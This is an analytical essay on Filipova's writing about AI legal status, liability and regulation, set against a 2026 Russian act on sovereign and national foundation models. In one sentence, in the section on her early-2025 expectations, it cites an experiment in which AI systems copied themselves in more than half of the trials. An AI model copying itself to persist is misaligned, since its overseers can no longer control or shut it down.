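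The second, *Intelligent Robots, Cyborgs, Genetically Enhanced Individuals, Chimeras* (Filipova, 2024), sets out a dilemma about future robots with strong AI. If they remain objects in law, they won't be able to perform some functions in place of people. If they become legal subjects and are also cleverer than people, society may stop being centred on human beings. Filipova concludes that as long as the law puts humans first, robots cannot have legal personality, because it would be contrary to people's interests. This counts against her fifth option but not the other four.

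She also reports other authors' proposals for limited personality. Abrosimov's list of robot rights includes a right to make mistakes, on the ground that nobody can yet write error-free software. Such a right raises the question of who would compensate people harmed by those mistakes. Filipova predicts that virtual "personalities" will probably get a minimum of rights and duties over time if they need these to replace people in various tasks, but she doesn't say that she would welcome this.

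Filipova gives her clearest preference in an earlier article, *Future of the Artificial Intelligence* (Filipova, 2023), which the reviewers don't cite on this point. She and her co-author Vadim Koroteev, then a fourth-year law student, suggest that the best solution may be to add AI systems to the Civil Code's list of objects of civil rights. The law would then treat some systems as ordinary objects and others as electronic agents, depending on what they do. Both robots and virtual systems could be agents.

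This fits with the later article if a quasi-subject doesn't have legal personality, and she seems to use the term that way. It also puts her view closest to the second or fourth model of status, or a mixture of the two. But her position concerns status, and she doesn't attach a rule on compensation to it.

The reviewers' criticism is therefore right, and their two references don't weaken it. One can infer at most that Filipova would, for now, make people or companies pay, since she rejects full personality for robots and accepts that AI systems are property. The delivery robot carries groceries and makes no contracts, so under her 2023 proposal it would probably be an ordinary object, and the pedestrian would most naturally claim against the grocery company. A program that ordered the groceries and agreed the price might be an electronic agent. Filipova doesn't say whether its owner, its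 developer or an insurance fund would bear the loss if it made a ruinous deal.

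## Does Filipova want a single AI law, and how does the 2026 act compare with her views?

Filipova expects AI law to become more unified. But she does not ask for a single Russian AI law, or set out what one should contain, in her 2024 article or in the 2025 textbook's account of regulation. She mostly describes what other countries have chosen and guesses what Russia will do. At the start of 2025 she reported that the government planned no such law, and eighteen months later parliament passed one.

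### One law or many

Under sectoral regulation, health officials might write the rules for diagnostic software and transport officials the rules for driverless lorries, while general regulation puts both products under one statute with one set of definitions. Sectoral rules can fit the work closely because the people who write them know the field. But a chatbot that helps doctors, schoolchildren and accountants belongs to no single sector, and two ministries may define AI differently. A general law avoids these problems, but it has to suit products as different as spam filters and surgical robots. The EU deals with this by imposing heavier duties on riskier systems.

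Filipova's division of countries into soft, hard and hybrid regulators mixes up how broad a law is with how strict it is. These are separate choices, since a general law can be mild and a rule for one sector can be an outright ban. Her main example of both a general law and a strict one is the EU's AI regulation, so she tends to treat a move towards general law as a move towards strictness.

She won't name a best regulatory model, and she quotes the legal scholar Arzamasov's warning that a model may work for a while and then need replacing. But she thinks a simple choice between banning and permitting AI development is bound to fail, and that countries with balanced regulation have a good chance of growing faster, partly because they attract investment.

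### What she expected in early 2025

The government's 2020 Concept expired in 2024, and ministers planned to approve a successor in 2025. Filipova, relying on a December 2024 article in parliament's newspaper, wrote that the draft included no plans for an AI law and gave priority to regulating each sector according to its own features. She concluded that Russia was keeping its "vertical" approach rather than switching to a "horizontal" one.

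The digital ministry prepared a draft Digital Code in 2023 to bring order to scattered and contradictory laws on digital technology, including AI. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises the President on civil law, did not support the draft. The drafters took it back for more work and were to resubmit it no earlier than 2025. Filipova thought the code would make Russian regulation more general and somewhat stricter, if it ever passed.

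Her other reason to expect stricter rules was growing awareness of AI's risks. Her chapter on the future of AI suggests what risks she had in mind. It includes a late 2024 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves in more than half of the trials. But she says only that this awareness will "possibly" contribute to a gradual shift, and she gives no date.

Her chapter on international law describes another route to a general AI law. In April 2024 the parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, approved a draft model law on AI. After an expert review that October, the drafters put more emphasis on risk and let states restrict high-risk uses. The member governments were to agree on the text in 2025, and Filipova wrote that it would then become a basis for harmonising national laws. A model law is only a template,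 but if the Russian government helped to agree on one, it would presumably have some use for it. Filipova does not mention the model law in her account of Russia's plans.

### Has she called for a framework law?

A framework law sets definitions, principles and powers and leaves the detail to later rules. Filipova comes closest to endorsing a general law of any kind in the conclusion of her 2024 article, where she describes a trend towards unified legislation for all AI systems, with or without bodies, with restrictions that will depend on the level of risk. Her evidence is largely European, but she also cites a Stanford survey of 127 countries in which the number of AI-related laws rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022.

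The article also cites a June 2023 news report that Russia was working on an AI law. By early 2025 both the plans and her forecast had changed. In 2018 she had already published an article whose English title includes "the need for regulation in Russia", but that regulation could take the form of one law or several.

Filipova had a reason to be wary of copying the EU's AI law, the most famous general law on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the EU's approach, Filipova (2023) expected European standards to spread to other countries. But she also found a flaw that the EU could not remove without giving up its approach. European rules put human beings at the centre, while the leading powers are trying to build AI that is superior to human beings. If she is right, a Russian version of the EU's law would have the same flaw.

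Filipova is more definite about what the rules should achieve. In the textbook's chapter on regulation, she makes several demands in her own voice:

- People should be able to deal with a human when an algorithm would otherwise make decisions about them.
- Where AI is unavoidable, they have a right to know that they are dealing with it.
- Checks should be as strict as possible in areas such as justice, law enforcement, health care and hiring.
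- Legal acts should require technology that makes algorithms transparent.

Parliament could meet these demands with one statute or a dozen, and Filipova doesn't say which she would prefer. The 2026 act is therefore better judged by whether it meets them than by whether she wanted an AI law.

### Other Russian views

Yulia Kharitonova heads a centre for legal research on AI at Moscow State University and was one of the two official reviewers of Filipova's textbook. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом* ("Principles of AI Development and Their Legal Enactment in Russia and Abroad"), Kharitonova argues it is too early to write principles for AI regulation into statute, because the technology is still developing rapidly and lawmakers are still working out a common approach.

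Courts have to apply any principle written into a statute. That is a difficulty even though principles may be the safest thing to legislate early, since "respect human rights" will age better than a limit on the size of a model. Filipova's own discussion of transparency supports Kharitonova. Filipova accepts that complete technical transparency is impossible, so lawyers have to turn the principle into narrower duties, such as explaining how a system reaches its results. A law that only required AI to be transparent would leave judges to define those duties.

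Neznamov and colleagues at Sberbank see an international preference for flexible rules over one-size-fits-all ones. They call Russia's own approach a hybrid, a word Filipova uses for China's. The term fits Russia's position in 2025, when the 2019 Strategy and the AI ethics code applied to every sector but most binding rules covered narrow subjects such as driverless vehicles or recommendation algorithms. Sberbank's lawyers have an interest in flexibility because the bank develops GigaChat, one of the large models that the new act covers.

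Filipova also reports that some lawyers want a separate branch of "robot law". She doesn't adopt the idea.

### How the bill shrank

The original bill had a different title, "On the Principles of State Regulation of Areas of Use of AI Technology in Russia", and a much wider scope. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, the bill covered the entire AI market and allocated liability among the participants in detail. It also contained a ban on cross-border AI services, a category of "trusted models" and rules on copyright in works made by AI.

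The presidential council that had declined to support the Digital Code criticised this bill too. Denuo, another law firm, reports that its experts thought parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters then removed all four of these elements.

The council's objections explain the loss of the liability and copyright rules well. They explain the loss of the ban on cross-border services less well, since that is hardly a question of civil law. The obstacle Filipova emphasises is large developers using ethics codes to delay legislation, but the known opposition to this bill came from a council protecting the Civil Code, which objected to how the bill fitted existing law.

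On 22 June, the news site www1.ru reported in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) that mandatory labelling of AI content had been dropped, and that the drafters had left copyright, training on protected works, liability and data centres to later rules. However, the final text does cover training on protected works.

The State Duma passed the bill in its second and third readings on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it, and it went to the President on 17 July. Interfax reported that the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July.

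### What the act does

The act has 13 articles, and almost all its rules concern large foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and GigaChat. It creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national models. The developer of either kind must be a company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than half the votes. Foreign investors can therefore hold a minority stake. The model must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government has yet to design this check.

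The categories differ in where the model comes from. The Russian developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components released under an open-source licence, so a Russian company could build on a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek. This concession is sensible because training a large model from scratch is very expensive, but it makes the meaning of "national" rather loose.

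Developers in both categories can get state support and easier access to data. Training their models on copyrighted works doesn't infringe copyright if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers such as a paywall. Denuo assumes that they won't have to pay the authors. The law on personal data still applies to the data they collect.

In return, these developers must keep their models secure, set rules for operating them and maintain technical documentation. Pepeliaev Group notes that other developers of large models don't have these duties. However, anyone who provides a large model must tell users who owns the rights to what they make with it.

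The act doesn't ban foreign models, but the government may allow only sovereign or national models in certain cases. According to the bill's explanatory note, this was meant mainly for state information systems, though Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list of cases could be longer.

People who make audio or video with a large model now have the right to attach a notice that they used AI. Platforms must make this possible if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day, can carry advertising aimed at Russian consumers, and meet certain other conditions. People could already label their own videos, so the main practical change is that these platforms must provide a labelling feature.

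The act takes effect in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the main provisions came into force.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models, developers' duties, labelling and the government's powers follow.
- **1 September 2032:** a transition period ends. Until then, information systems whose large models existed or were in use on 1 March 2027 are exempt from any requirement to switch to sovereign or national ones, provided that they process and store data in Russia.

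Oddly, the copyright exception seems to have applied since September (Pepeliaev Group gives no later date), but only to categories of model that won't legally exist until March.

Much depends on rules the government still has to write. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first of them in autumn 2026. Vyacheslav Volodin, the chairman of the State Duma, calls the act a framework law in the Duma's notice of the vote and says deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year.

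### How it compares with Filipova's views

By Filipova's criteria, the 2026 act is probably closer to vertical regulation than to horizontal. It is general in that it applies to a large model whether a bank, a school or a ministry uses it, but it covers only this kind of AI, an approach that resembles the Chinese method as she describes it. The original bill would have departed much more clearly from vertical regulation.

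The act is also mostly soft. Filipova had said that Russian regulation starts from a wish to help AI develop and remove barriers, and the act follows that approach by providing money, data and a copyright exception. So she was right about the direction of policy, even though the plans she reported did not include an AI law. The main exception to this softness is the power to require Russian models, which could lead foreign companies to lose customers.

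The act's principles partly match Filipova's. Open Systems, a Russian technology publisher, lists technological independence, human rights and respect for traditional values among them. Filipova puts human rights first, and the 2020 Concept already included technological sovereignty. Her own list of principles has no equivalent to respect for traditional values, but the Chinese experts' draft AI law that she summarises in the textbook requires respect for socialist values. That draft also proposed stricter supervision of foundation models in general, whereas the Russian act applies its specific safety duties only to developers who want a privileged status.

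Here the act departs furthest from the risk-based approach she describes. A company that releases a powerful model without applying for either status avoids the duties on security, operating rules and documentation, while a company that applies takes them on even if its model is less dangerous. The act can be partly defended because the government can require sovereign or national models where a failure would do the most harm, and the duties would then apply. But nothing obliges the government to choose those cases by risk, and it could instead choose them to protect Russian developers from competition.

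The 2026 act largely fails to meet Filipova's demand for the strictest checks in sensitive fields, which include law enforcement and health care. Denuo says that computer vision and specialised AI products fall outside the act, so it would normally not cover a face-recognition system used by the police or a program that reads X-rays. Other laws may cover some of these uses.

Optional labelling doesn't satisfy her either. She thinks people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and she counts deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) among the abuses that regulation should prevent. People who make deepfakes to deceive others are the least likely to label them voluntarily. China already required labels when she was writing, and she describes a 2024 Chinese proposal to add hidden labels to a file's metadata. The law firms' summaries of the Russian act also mention no right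 to deal with a human instead of a machine.

Now that the liability rules have been removed, the act does not settle who is liable for harm, and neither does Filipova. It also has no stricter category for strong AI, which worries her most. Denuo notes that businesses already use models with three billion parameters or more, well above the act's threshold. The act therefore puts a fairly modest commercial model in the same category as one far more capable than any human.
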